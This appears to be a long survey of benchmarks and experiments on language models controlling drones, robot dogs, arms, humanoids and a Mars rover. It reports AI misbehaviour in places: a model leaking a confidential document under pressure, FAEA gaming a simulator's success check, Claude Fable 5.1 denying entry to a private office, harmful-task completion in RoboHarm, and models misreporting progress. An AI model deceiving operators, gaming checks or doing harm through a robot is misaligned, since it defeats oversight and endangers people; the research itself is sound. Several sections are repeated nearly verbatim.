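In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, from mid-2026, a small drone had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Rescue services could use such a system, and so could someone who wants to spy on people. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, split the task into five parts and simulated them in a benchmark called Drone-Bench. The company ran the tests itself and did not give Anthropic access to the benchmark.

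The model had to write software for each part. One program had to turn videos of the office into a 3D model and then into a map of obstacles. Others had to work out the drone's position on the map from its camera view, fly it from room to room, recognise the person from a reference photo, and keep them in view at a steady distance. Andon Labs' staff wrote their own versions with the help of coding agents, and a model passed a part if its software did at least as well as theirs.

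Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models. It passed every part except the 3D model, where it reached about 47% of the staff's level. On the real drone, its software recognised and followed a person better than the staff's did. The software could not get the drone from one room to another, because errors in the 3D model carried over into the drone's estimate of its own position. In one flight, the drone hit a wall that the software had misidentified as a doorway.

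Fable 5 was also inconsistent. Over ten simulated runs, it reached the staff's level at least once on four of the parts, but its average reached that level on only three. Anthropic estimates that models' average performance is about six months behind their best. For a drone that flies near people, the average and worst runs matter more than the best one.

Language models are too slow to steer a moving drone, so Drone-Bench has them write the steering program beforehand. In an online discussion, *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, the benchmark's developers said that when a model instead gave one command at a time, such as "go forward 3m", the drone moved too slowly to follow anyone, and the models were "really bad at this" anyway. Fable 5 was much better at preparing its code. It worked out the camera's tilt to within four degrees from the grout lines on the floor,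 and it built a rough copy of one test environment to find bugs before submitting.

The tests covered one office, a few people and slow flight, so they don't show how the software would perform outdoors or in a crowd. Anthropic expects that once models pass such tests reliably, their users will feel pressure to see human oversight as a burden. This has already happened with coding agents, whose users approved nearly every command at first but within months let them work for long stretches with little supervision.

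### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

In the robot-dog and drone projects, the model mainly wrote code. Berman and colleagues compared this approach with other ways of connecting a model to a robot, using twelve models from five companies. Most of the tests ran in a physics simulator, on machines ranging from a pendulum to Unitree's G1 humanoid.

| Interface | What the language model does | Results in July 2026 |
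|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses every force, joint torque or hand movement | Claude Opus 4.6 kept the Go2 balanced but could not stand it up; no model completed more than 5.5% of its attempts with an arm |
| Code | Writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into movements | Several models balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds |
| Training | Sets up reinforcement learning, then uses the policy that results | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies for legged robots, in four-hour sessions |
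| Supervision | Gives commands to a policy that somebody else trained | Models completed simple navigation tasks, and far more arm tasks than under direct control |

### The speed gap

To balance a legged robot by direct control in real time, a model would have to make a decision about every 12 milliseconds. In July 2026 the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds per decision even without reasoning first, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. With a high reasoning setting, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds.

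Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while a model worked on its next command, so their results for legged robots show what the models could do if they answered instantly. Even then, no model got the G1 to stand up from the floor in a single attempt. Opus 4.6 also never got the Go2 to its feet in tests where the robot could start on its back. Faster models would remove one obstacle to controlling a humanoid's joints directly, but slow responses did not cause these failures.

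The other interfaces largely avoid the speed gap. A Python program or a trained policy runs at full speed by itself, and the language model only has to write it beforehand or give it an occasional instruction. A real legged robot can't be paused, so these are the interfaces an agent could use today to keep one upright.

The simulator also made the tests easier because the researchers could reset it after every fall, whereas somebody has to pick up a real robot and may have to repair it. Only a few models ever balanced a robot robustly at the first attempt. For the simpler exercises, the researchers also invented a game similar to pinball, in which the model keeps a ball in the air with flippers, to rule out that models had memorised well-known problems. Newer models' first attempts at this game and at balancing a pendulum were mostly no better than older models' attempts, but newer models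 improved more afterwards by changing their approach when something failed.

### Robot arms and the pointer

A fixed arm cannot fall over, so Berman and colleagues left the simulator running during the arm tests. After each movement, the model received camera images and force readings from the gripper and replied with seven numbers that set the hand's next movement. On 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, models controlling the arm directly succeeded in 0 to 5.5% of attempts. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes in 200 attempts. Newer models reached and grasped the right object more often than older ones but seldom finished the task.

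Every model did better with a pointer, a small red X that it could move around the image from the gripper's camera to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, the pointer raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%, or from 3 to 16 successes in 50 attempts, which is too large a change to put down to luck. Depth maps and labelled outlines around the objects made hardly any difference, although they contain much the same information for the whole image. The models seem to have recognised the plate well enough, but they could not judge exactly where it was in relation to the hand.

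In tests with a simulated robot dog, telling the model the robot's compass heading in degrees similarly improved the results of every model and reasoning setting that Berman and colleagues tried. Extra reasoning made little difference to most models on most tasks and sometimes worsened the results.

The pointer would be harder to provide on a real robot than in the simulator, which presumably has the exact position of every object. A real robot would need a depth camera and a recognition model, and both make mistakes. Building the tool would still be a far smaller engineering job than training a new language model.

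### Supervising a trained policy

To supervise the robot dog, a model sent speeds to its pretrained walking policy. Berman and colleagues scored eleven simulated navigation tasks on a scale from 0 to 100, and Mythos Preview did best with 54. Models could manage simple trips but reliably failed at tasks that required keeping track of where the robot had been. In one test, a model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to give all its movement commands in advance. Practice runs helped a lot there, but on a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial after twenty practice runs.

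For the arm, the researchers paired each language model with MolmoAct, a VLA. MolmoAct proposed every movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On the 40 kitchen tasks, which MolmoAct knew, every language model succeeded far more often than it did under direct control, but every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview fell further below MolmoAct's success rate than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did because it overrode good proposals too often. On a task that the policy already does well, an agent would get the best result by starting the policy and not intervening.

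Berman and colleagues then created three new tasks, and MolmoAct alone failed every attempt at them. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did better, though a single success was enough for that. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed in a substantial share of its attempts. Each model had 36 attempts, so small differences between them mean little. Older Claude models accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often on these tasks as on the familiar ones, which suggests that they were not judging the proposals at all.

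Mythos Preview's readiness to override the policy therefore made it fail at some familiar tasks and probably helped it succeed at some new ones. A good supervisor would have to know whether a task is familiar or new to the policy. A language-model agent that sends unusual requests to a robot would often be giving it new tasks, for which the policy has no suitable training and supervision helps most.

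### The robot dog outside the simulator

Berman and colleagues also let models steer a real Go2, but in too few runs to give success rates. In one task, the robot started about 25 feet from an overturned table marked with a large blue X, facing away from it. The model had to turn the robot around and walk it to within a metre of the table. Many models stopped too early. Older ones missed the table and walked the robot past it while reporting that they were getting closer.

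xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table, and the robot charged at the door until the researchers stopped it. In another run, Opus 4.6 had an aiming mark in the centre of its camera image and concluded that a small trash can to the left of the mark was out of the way. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers intervened. No model managed one loop of the office hallways. Some missed the opening to the next corridor, and others believed that they had already turned into it.

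The trained policy handled the walking, so these were failures of vision and memory. They happened on the same type of robot that Opus 4.7 had connected to and programmed in minutes. The tests took place in an office with people ready to step in, so the worst outcome was a dragged trash can, but with no one nearby the robot would have hit the glass door.

### Errands with ready-made skills

Using a wheeled robot removes most of the difficulty of moving, so it shows the language model's planning more clearly. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, October 2025) describes a test that Andon Labs ran with a TurtleBot 4, a low wheeled robot with a camera, lidar and no arms. The robot's own software made maps, planned paths and avoided obstacles. The language model could tell the robot to drive, turn, take a photo, go to a point on the map or return to its charger, and exchange messages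 with people in the office.

Sharrock and colleagues had language models control a robot to pass somebody the butter. Each model made five attempts at the whole delivery and at each of five subtasks, such as finding the delivered packages and working out which bag probably held butter. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, succeeding in 40% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 37%, GPT-5 in 30% and Llama 4 Maverick in 7%. Three people who steered the same robot through a web page, with the same tools and no advance knowledge of the tasks or the building, averaged 95%.

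With 30 attempts per model, the difference between 40% and 37% is a single success, which is too little to show which model is better. The gap between the models and the humans is too large to be chance. In one subtask, the person who had asked for the butter was no longer at the place marked on the map, and the model had to notice this and ask or keep looking. All six models failed every attempt, 30 in total, while the human participants always succeeded. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing a delivery, before anyone could have taken the butter.

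Some of the failures were dangerous to the robot. A model drove it down stairs until the researchers added to the instructions that it had wheels. Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody can write down every such fact about a robot and its surroundings in advance. Once they had this instruction, the models avoided stairs, but they often failed to recognise them. In one case a model tried to warn people about some stairs, moved closer to take a picture and drove off the edge. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained specially to reason about the physical world, scored 27%, lower than the general Gemini 2.5 Pro.

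Sharrock and colleagues also tried to manipulate models through the robot's condition. They let the battery run low, made the model believe the charger had broken, and offered to fix the charger in exchange for information about a confidential document on a colleague's laptop. Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, possibly because it couldn't make out what the document was. GPT-5 declined to share the text but told the person where the open laptop was.

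In February 2026, Lima, Vinci and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence described a similar design for a robot with an arm in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*. OpenAI's o3 model did the planning. It could call a fixed list of skills that the robot's existing software carried out, such as driving, looking, picking up, placing and inserting. After each action, the model received a message about whether the action had worked, checked for unexpected events and planned again. The design resembles Google's SayCan, but with a much stronger language model and feedback after every step.

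The robot could complete fairly long jobs. When Lima and colleagues told it to take all objects to one table, it used a box to carry several at once, collected a bleach bottle not mentioned in the instructions, and went back to check that it had left nothing behind. When asked to take a box containing a multimeter to another table, it went to look at that table first, because looking while carrying the box would have tipped the multimeter out.

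The experiments were demonstrations, so there is no success rate to compare with Butter-Bench. The arm had two emergency stops. In the first, the model chose a screwdriver over a power drill, although its instructions described the screwdriver as harder to grasp, and a person pressed the stop button because the arm was about to hit the table. The second was triggered when a cable on the arm became too tight. Both times the model waited until a person had dealt with the problem and then continued.

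Lima and colleagues found the system sensitive to the wording of its instructions. They often had to state a safety rule in several places, and the model still occasionally broke these rules. It sometimes put an object on a table without checking for free space. The system could look for unexpected events only between actions, so in simulation, a farm robot whose battery ran low during a drive kept moving away from its charger until the drive ended.

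The design's strength was that it was easy to adapt to another robot. Lima and colleagues took about a day to move it from the indoor robot to the farm robot, which has different tasks and software. Most of the work was rewriting the instructions and connecting the same tools to the new robot's commands, though they tested the result only in simulation. Giving an agent access to a new type of robot may therefore take little work, provided that the robot already has working skills and software that accepts commands.

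### A drive on Mars

The drive with the highest stakes had the most human checking. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes on Mars that Claude had planned, covering 210 metres and then 246 metres. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, described the drives in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Signals take so long to reach Mars that nobody can steer the rover live, so for 28 years human planners have studied the terrain, marked waypoints along a route and sent the whole plan at once. A model that takes minutes to answer is fast enough for this kind of planning.

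According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving. Claude studied pictures taken from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised its draft. It wrote the result in Rover Markup Language, the rovers' programming language. The rover's navigation software steered around obstacles between waypoints.

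JPL then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything. Engineers also reviewed the route and made small changes. At one narrow passage between sand ripples, they had ground-level images that Claude did not have, and they split the route there into shorter segments. NASA JPL says the AI created the route without input from human route planners, which is accurate for the draft but leaves out these corrections.

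The engineers estimate that this method would halve their route-planning time. Two short drives are too few to show how often Claude would plan a dangerous one, and the Spirit rover got permanently stuck in sand in 2009 on a route that people had planned. But Claude did write commands that needed only minor edits before an expensive robot executed them correctly. A warehouse or farm could copy the arrangement at lower cost, with a simulator to check each plan and a person to approve it. If the operator chose to remove that person, the simulator would be the last check.

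### What a test of the model alone misses

Berman and colleagues combined most of their results into one score per model. The score roughly tripled over several generations of development, from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. Adding the pointer made Mythos Preview about five times as successful on ten arm tasks. The two gains are measured differently, but they suggest that a better tool can help as much as a much better model.

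The best interface can also change as models improve. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, October 2026), a test by the data company Toloka, found that GPT-6 Astra sorted objects correctly on a real two-armed robot in 90% of attempts when it steered the robot from images, and in 30% when it wrote a conventional program. In Berman and colleagues' tests with older models, writing a program usually worked better than choosing each movement.

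A finding that a model cannot do some physical task may therefore stop being true when somebody writes a better tool, even without a new model. Berman and colleagues conclude that safety evaluators should treat a model's level of access as a central part of the system they test.

Tests of a model without a robot can also overstate how safely it behaves. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (December 2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in text and then acted out with a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so a household should not expect failures at these rates.

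In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. An operator who relies on the agent's own account would miss such an entry and would need camera footage or the robot's position log to discover it. A fixed list of permitted skills also offers limited protection. Lima and colleagues' farm robot had no command for flying, so it could not have flown to Paris even if the model had not refused the request. But fetching an object is a normal command for a household robot, so a list of skills would not rule out bringing the knife, which was the wrong object.

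In some tests, objects had swapped places, and in others the instruction named a different object, such as a frying pan instead of a moka pot. With swapped objects, the vision-language-action model (VLA) π0.5 succeeded 25% of the time on average, and CaP-Agent0, which uses a general language model, succeeded 20% of the time. With changed instructions, π0.5 averaged under 1% and CaP-Agent0 16%. The older VLAs OpenVLA and π0 failed every attempt at both. The language model was better at understanding unfamiliar requests, which matters for an agent that sends them, but no system here was close to usable.

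Fu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 Coder, a small language model with seven billion parameters, to write better robot programs. On a real arm, its success rate rose from 24% to 84% at lifting a cube and from 12% to 76% at stacking cubes, with 25 attempts at each. Human-written programs scored 92% and 84%. A modest amount of practice on robot tasks can therefore greatly raise a language model's score, at least on the tasks it practised.

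A second study from early 2026, *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu), reported much higher scores. It connected Claude Opus 4.5 to three robot simulators through Anthropic's standard kit for software agents. The system, called FAEA ("Frontier Agent as Embodied Agent"), succeeded on 84.9% of the 120 tasks in LIBERO, 85.7% of 70 trials in ManiSkill3 and 96% of the 50 tasks in MetaWorld. On LIBERO, π0 scored 86.0% after fine-tuning, and on MetaWorld the best VLA in the comparison scored 68.2%.

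These figures measure different things, as Tsui and colleagues acknowledge.

A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark:

odds = 10^(difference in rating / 400)

GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2051, compared with about 1250 for π0, the best model in the index in October 2024. The difference of about 800 points gives odds of roughly 100 to 1 in GPT-6.2 Astra's favor. These odds measure relative performance. π0 completed only 5.0% of its attempts on RoboLab, so a model can beat it nearly every time and still fail most of its own tasks.

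## Benchmarks comparing general language models with robot-specific models

In November 2026, two general language models ranked above every dedicated robot model on the Robot Intelligence Index, which combines many robot benchmarks into one rating. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second. The top language model finished only about one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots. Both results come from *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by Playground, the company that runs the index.

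Researchers score language models on robot tasks in two main ways. In one, the model writes a program that calls functions for finding objects, planning paths and moving the arm. In the other, the model looks at camera images and replies with the gripper's next position, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. This is a form of direct control, but the model does not have to work out the joint angles. Ordinary software does that, using a calculation called inverse kinematics. For a flat arm with two segments of lengths a and b, whose gripper must reach the point (x, y), the elbow angle follows from:

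cos(elbow) = (x² + y² − a² − b²) / (2ab)

An arm with six or seven joints needs a longer calculation for the same purpose, usually a numerical search. Because the software works out how to move the joints, a model that can judge where a gripper should go can in principle use arms of many different shapes.

### How much the functions and the simulator contribute

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a code-writing model's score comes from the functions people prepare for it. Twelve models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to the other. The researchers ran 100 trials of each task at each level of help.

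At the level with the most help, a program could call ready-made functions for whole manoeuvres, and the simulator supplied the exact position of every object. At the next level, the program had to find the objects with a camera and recognition software. The level after that replaced the ready-made functions with the tools they were built from, such as one that outlines a named object in an image. The last level also removed the examples of how to use these tools. Average success fell as the help decreased.

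Programs that seven of the researchers wrote with the same functions succeeded 88.5% of the time, more often than any model's. But the researchers could debug their programs before scoring, while a model had to get its program right the first time.

Most models did better when they could read error messages and write a corrected program. A written description of what had changed in the scene after each attempt also helped, but adding raw camera images made the models worse. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because models rarely train on code and pictures of physical work together. They used these findings to build CaP-Agent0, which also drafts several programs at once and has a library of nine helper functions. CaP-Agent0 roughly matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. The helper functions came from successful programs for those same seven tasks, which probably inflates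 the result.

The comparison with VLAs used 30 other simulated tasks from LIBERO-PRO, which alters the tasks of an older benchmark, LIBERO. Some tasks swapped the positions of objects, and others changed the instruction to name a different object, such as a frying pan instead of a moka pot. π0.5 averaged 25% with swapped objects and under 1% with changed instructions, while CaP-Agent0 averaged 20% and 16%. The older VLAs OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on both. The language model's advantage was understanding unfamiliar requests, which matters for an agent that sends them, but no system was close to usable.

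Fu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 Coder, a small language model with seven billion parameters, to write better robot programs. In 25 attempts at each task on a real arm, its success rate rose from 24% to 84% at lifting a cube and from 12% to 76% at stacking cubes. The human programs scored 92% and 84%. A modest amount of practice on robot tasks can therefore raise a language model's score a great deal, at least on the tasks it practised.

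Tsui, Fang and Hwu reported much higher scores in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (early 2026). Their system, FAEA ("Frontier Agent as Embodied Agent"), connected Claude Opus 4.5 to three robot simulators through Anthropic's standard kit for software agents. It succeeded on 84.9% of the 120 tasks in LIBERO, 85.7% of 70 trials in ManiSkill3 and 96% of the 50 tasks in MetaWorld. On LIBERO, π0 scored 86.0% after fine-tuning, and on MetaWorld the best VLA in the comparison scored 68.2%.

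These figures measure different things, as Tsui and colleagues acknowledge. The VLAs worked from camera images, whereas FAEA read the exact positions of objects from the simulator. FAEA could also keep running scripts until one worked. If each script had an independent 20% chance of working, an agent with ten tries would solve about 89% of its tasks (1 − 0.8^10). The number of tries did matter in practice, and FAEA scored 70.6% on LIBERO with a limit of ten per task.

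A real robot offers neither advantage, because it has to estimate positions from its sensors and a failed attempt may leave the cup on the floor. Even with exact positions, FAEA did not solve the most delicate tasks. It never inserted a peg into a hole, while a specialised policy trained on 100 demonstrations, with the same exact positions, succeeded 38% of the time. Finding a working script took between 2 and 25 minutes on average, depending on the type of task, and cost between $0.51 and $5.60.

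FAEA also found solutions that the researchers had not intended. In MetaWorld, one script read the simulator's internal data and another tried possible final positions until one counted as success. Tsui and colleagues scored both as failures. Because an agent that retries freely could do damage with a physical arm, they recommend an independent safety system that limits the arm's workspace, speed and force, and the number of retries.

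### Robocurve's tests and the limits of twenty attempts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra corrected its technique between attempts. Earlier language models had mostly needed a separate robot model to carry out their plans, but Astra chose the gripper's positions itself. 机器之心 (2026) reports in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* that a Carnegie Mellon researcher gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and the robot arm then did it on the first try.

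Robocurve is a two-person company that tests AI models on real robots. A profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, *Robocurve*, says Claude Fable 5 had already sometimes beaten MolmoAct2, a leading open VLA, on simple tasks. In the company's tests of GPT-6 Astra, reported by 机器之心, the model put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) puts Robocurve's cost per run at $0.94 for Astra and $2.12 for Claude Fable 5.1.

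A score of 19 out of 20 looks like 95% reliability, but the true rate could be a good deal lower. If a robot succeeds with probability p each time, independently, its chance of at least 19 successes in 20 attempts is:

20 × p^19 × (1 − p) + p^20

A robot with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in at least 19 of 20 attempts about 2.4% of the time, and one that fails much more often would almost never do so. A robot with a true rate of 99.9% would still fail at least once in 20 attempts about 2% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval for 19 successes in 20 attempts is 75% to 99.9%, so the same score could come from a robot that needs constant help or from one that could work most of a day alone.

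Even if a robot succeeded in 20 out of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester would need about 300 attempts without a failure. Tests of 20 attempts can still reveal large differences, such as the one between the block and the puzzle piece, where the interval for 2 successes out of 20 runs from 1% to 32%. These calculations assume that the objects, lighting and starting positions stay similar, so the robot's success rate in somebody's kitchen is even more uncertain.

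Robocurve has also tested whether models will do harm through a robot. 金融界's *GPT-6 Astra有害任务完成率62%，机械臂拼图仅成功2次* (2026) describes RoboHarm, a set of five tasks that includes stabbing a baby doll and putting a can of compressed air on a stove. GPT-6 Astra completed the task in 62% of its 100 attempts. A model can fail to complete a task because it refuses or because it lacks the skill, so scores could rise as models become more skilled, even if they are no more willing to do harm.

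### Steering from images, contact and two arms

Toloka's experiment used the same two-armed robot from Trossen AI and the same low-level controller to compare both ways of scoring a model. In the easier test, the robot had to put the only object on the table into the only container. In the harder one, it had to pick one of three objects by name and put it in the correct one of two containers. Each test had 20 fixed scenes.

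The program Astra wrote succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes, but in the harder ones it did far worse than steering from images. Toropov found that the program usually identified the right object but failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps, because a program has to allow for every awkward case in advance. Choosing from a menu of preset movements did worse, succeeding in 25% of the easier scenes.

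One engineer wrote the program in a couple of evenings, a job that would previously have taken several engineers months. Steering from images cost about $5 per episode and required adjustments for the model's delay. Both tests were pick-and-place tasks that one arm could do, so they provide little evidence about cooperation between arms.

*LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 16 household tasks, graded by how much control over contact they require. Each task was tried three times on a real robot and three times in a matching simulation. The easiest tasks, such as hanging a hat on a rack or nesting one cup in another, required choosing a good grip and lining things up. In the middle level, the robot also had to apply the right force while keeping its grip, for example to pull the cap off a marker or move jelly without damaging it. In the hardest tasks, it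 had to let go and grip again partway through, as when a bottle cap needs more turning than the gripper can manage in one twist.

On the real robot, Astra succeeded in 80.0% of trials at the easiest level and 47.6% at the middle one. At the hardest level, it sometimes turned the cap or moved the drawer a little but never finished a task. The simulated results were similar, so Yu and colleagues suggest using matched simulations for more of this testing.

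| Test of GPT-6 Astra on a real robot | Successes | Measured rate | True rates compatible with it (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robocurve, block into bowl | 19 of 20 | 95% | 75% to 99.9% |
| Robocurve, puzzle piece into slot | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| Toropov, harder test, steering from images | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| Toropov, harder test, written program | 6 of 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
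| Yu and colleagues, grip and alignment | 12 of 15 | 80% | 52% to 96% |
| Yu and colleagues, steady force | 10 of 21 | 48% | 26% to 70% |
| Yu and colleagues, changing grip under force | 0 of 12 | 0% | 0% to 26% |

The last three ranges were calculated as if each group of tasks were a single task. The true success rate behind the zero could be as high as about one in four, which is still too low for anyone to rely on.

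Evidence on two-arm work is mixed. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra used both arms of an AgileX robot to hold a carton and to lift a fruit basket clear of the table, without a dedicated controller to coordinate the arms. It also folded a T-shirt and stacked towel rolls into a pyramid. The researchers tried each of a dozen tabletop tasks only once or twice. Every attempt succeeded, which shows that Astra can do these tasks but almost nothing about how often it would succeed. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Astra never managed to unscrew a nut with one arm while holding the bolt steady with the other. That task requires one hand to resist the other's motion, whereas lifting a basket mostly requires both hands to move the same way.

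### Humanoids in simulation and in a kitchen

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, a benchmark in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1 with two three-fingered hands. A month earlier, the company, which compares AI models, had previewed AA-Robotics v0.1, a test with physical robot arms in its laboratory. In the simulation, a model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

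GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra's lead is probably real, but the difference between Fable 5.2 and Sol is too small to show which is better. With partial credit, the three models scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100.

The averages combine very uneven results across tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 30 episodes of three tasks (playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart), but in only 31 of 70 episodes of the other seven. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models put away only five dishes in total, and no model had any laundry in the washing machine when an attempt ended.

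Anthropic had found earlier in 2026 that language models could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) kept pretrained skills but removed the VLA. In this system from Stanford and Caltech, Astra called a library of skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers on a real G1. It used stored camera images to remember where it had seen things. In a kitchen new to the system, the robot gathered coffee bags on the island and threw away spoiled cartons. In another task, it fetched medicine that was out of view when the request came.

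Huh and colleagues published two demonstrations but no success rate. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) notes that the video is heavily sped up, the work took a long time, and the robot did none of the rummaging involved in ordinary tidying. The design could still be convenient for a robot-use agent, because the language model can use a new skill from the library without anyone retraining a VLA.

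*LIVIN* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra and the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with Ψ0, a robot foundation model for humanoids, in more realistic rooms. Each system controlled a simulated G1 for 35 tasks in digital copies of 30 lived-in homes, and none had trained on those homes. Besides reaching the right object, the systems had trouble making effective contact with it and completing tasks whose steps depend on one another.

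### Rankings against specialised robot models

Astra briefly took first place on the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of π0.5 and MolmoAct2, Williams reports. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo and NVIDIA's RoboLab in two setups. In "Direct", Astra worked alone, setting targets for both hands and looking again after one to five control steps. In "Hybrid", the robot-specific model π0.5 proposed the next 50 steps, and Astra either let the first few run or substituted a short correction. On RoboDojo, 85.6% of the steps in Hybrid followed π0.5 and 14.4% came from Astra.

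Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA and was a senior researcher on CaP-X, announced that putting Astra into his laboratory's robot framework had raised the framework's scores on every benchmark to about 99% overnight (quoted in 徐, 2026, *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*). A benchmark can no longer measure much progress once a system scores 99% on it, but scores on RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks are far lower.

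Playground's index allows a broader comparison, but its unit needs care. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark:

odds = 10^(difference in rating / 400)

GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2051, while π0, the best model in the index in October 2024, has a rating of about 1250. This difference of about 800 points means odds of roughly 100 to 1 in GPT-6.2 Astra's favor. The odds measure only relative performance. π0 completed 5.0% of its attempts on RoboLab, so a model can beat it nearly every time and still fail most of its own tasks.

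The leading model's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. The faster trend rests largely on two releases, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which added 281 points within eight days. Dedicated robot models have continued to improve at the slower rate. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months.

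Playground thinks AI companies are now training their general models specifically to control robots. Among 21 language models, those better at coding usually had higher robot ratings. However, GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict, and Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. General intelligence scores do not explain these gaps either. Playground concedes that public results cannot establish the cause, but robot training would fit with Fu and colleagues' results with their small model.

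### Whether general models will replace specialised ones

Roboticists disagree about what these results mean for VLAs. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could plausibly do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, does not expect Astra to take over everything, because it is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is too large to run on a robot. According to 徐, Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, predicted that GPT-7 could solve robot intelligence outright in 2027. Unitree's strength is making robot bodies, so it would benefit if capable software came from elsewhere, while companies that sell robot models have the opposite interest.

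Delay is the most serious objection. Astra pauses for seconds before a movement, which is fine when a block is lying still on a table but too slow to catch a falling cup. 机器之心 describes an attempt to have Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second. It lasted only five seconds because the model could not keep up. A robot that depends on a remote model also needs an onboard backup for when the connection fails.

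Early robot models were also slow. Google introduced RT-2, the first VLA, in 2023. Its largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced one to three commands a second. Current VLAs are many times faster, so a similar improvement in general models would not be surprising. It would be harder to achieve, though, because general models have to stay good at everything else while getting faster.

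Whether a general or robot-specific model is cheaper depends on how often the job recurs. The price of a completed task is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. For RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks, Playground calculates about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees per completed task. At one success in ten, that is about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt. If only the success rate changed, rising to nine in ten, a completed task would cost about $12. Playground projects that success rate within a year if the pace of improvement since September holds, but only about a quarter of tasks completed at the slower two-year pace.

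A specialised model costs more at the start and less per run than a general language model. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data per task for most of its "Robot Olympics" challenges. At an assumed $30 an hour for an operator, nine hours would cost $270, before adding the cost of the robot, engineers and training. The same $270 would pay for 54 language-model episodes at Toropov's $5 each. A factory that repeats one movement thousands of times would do better to train a specialised model. An agent that needs a box moved once would do better to pay for the language model, which needs no demonstrations recorded beforehand. Isola's expectation that robot control could spread quickly through the cloud relies on this kind of use.

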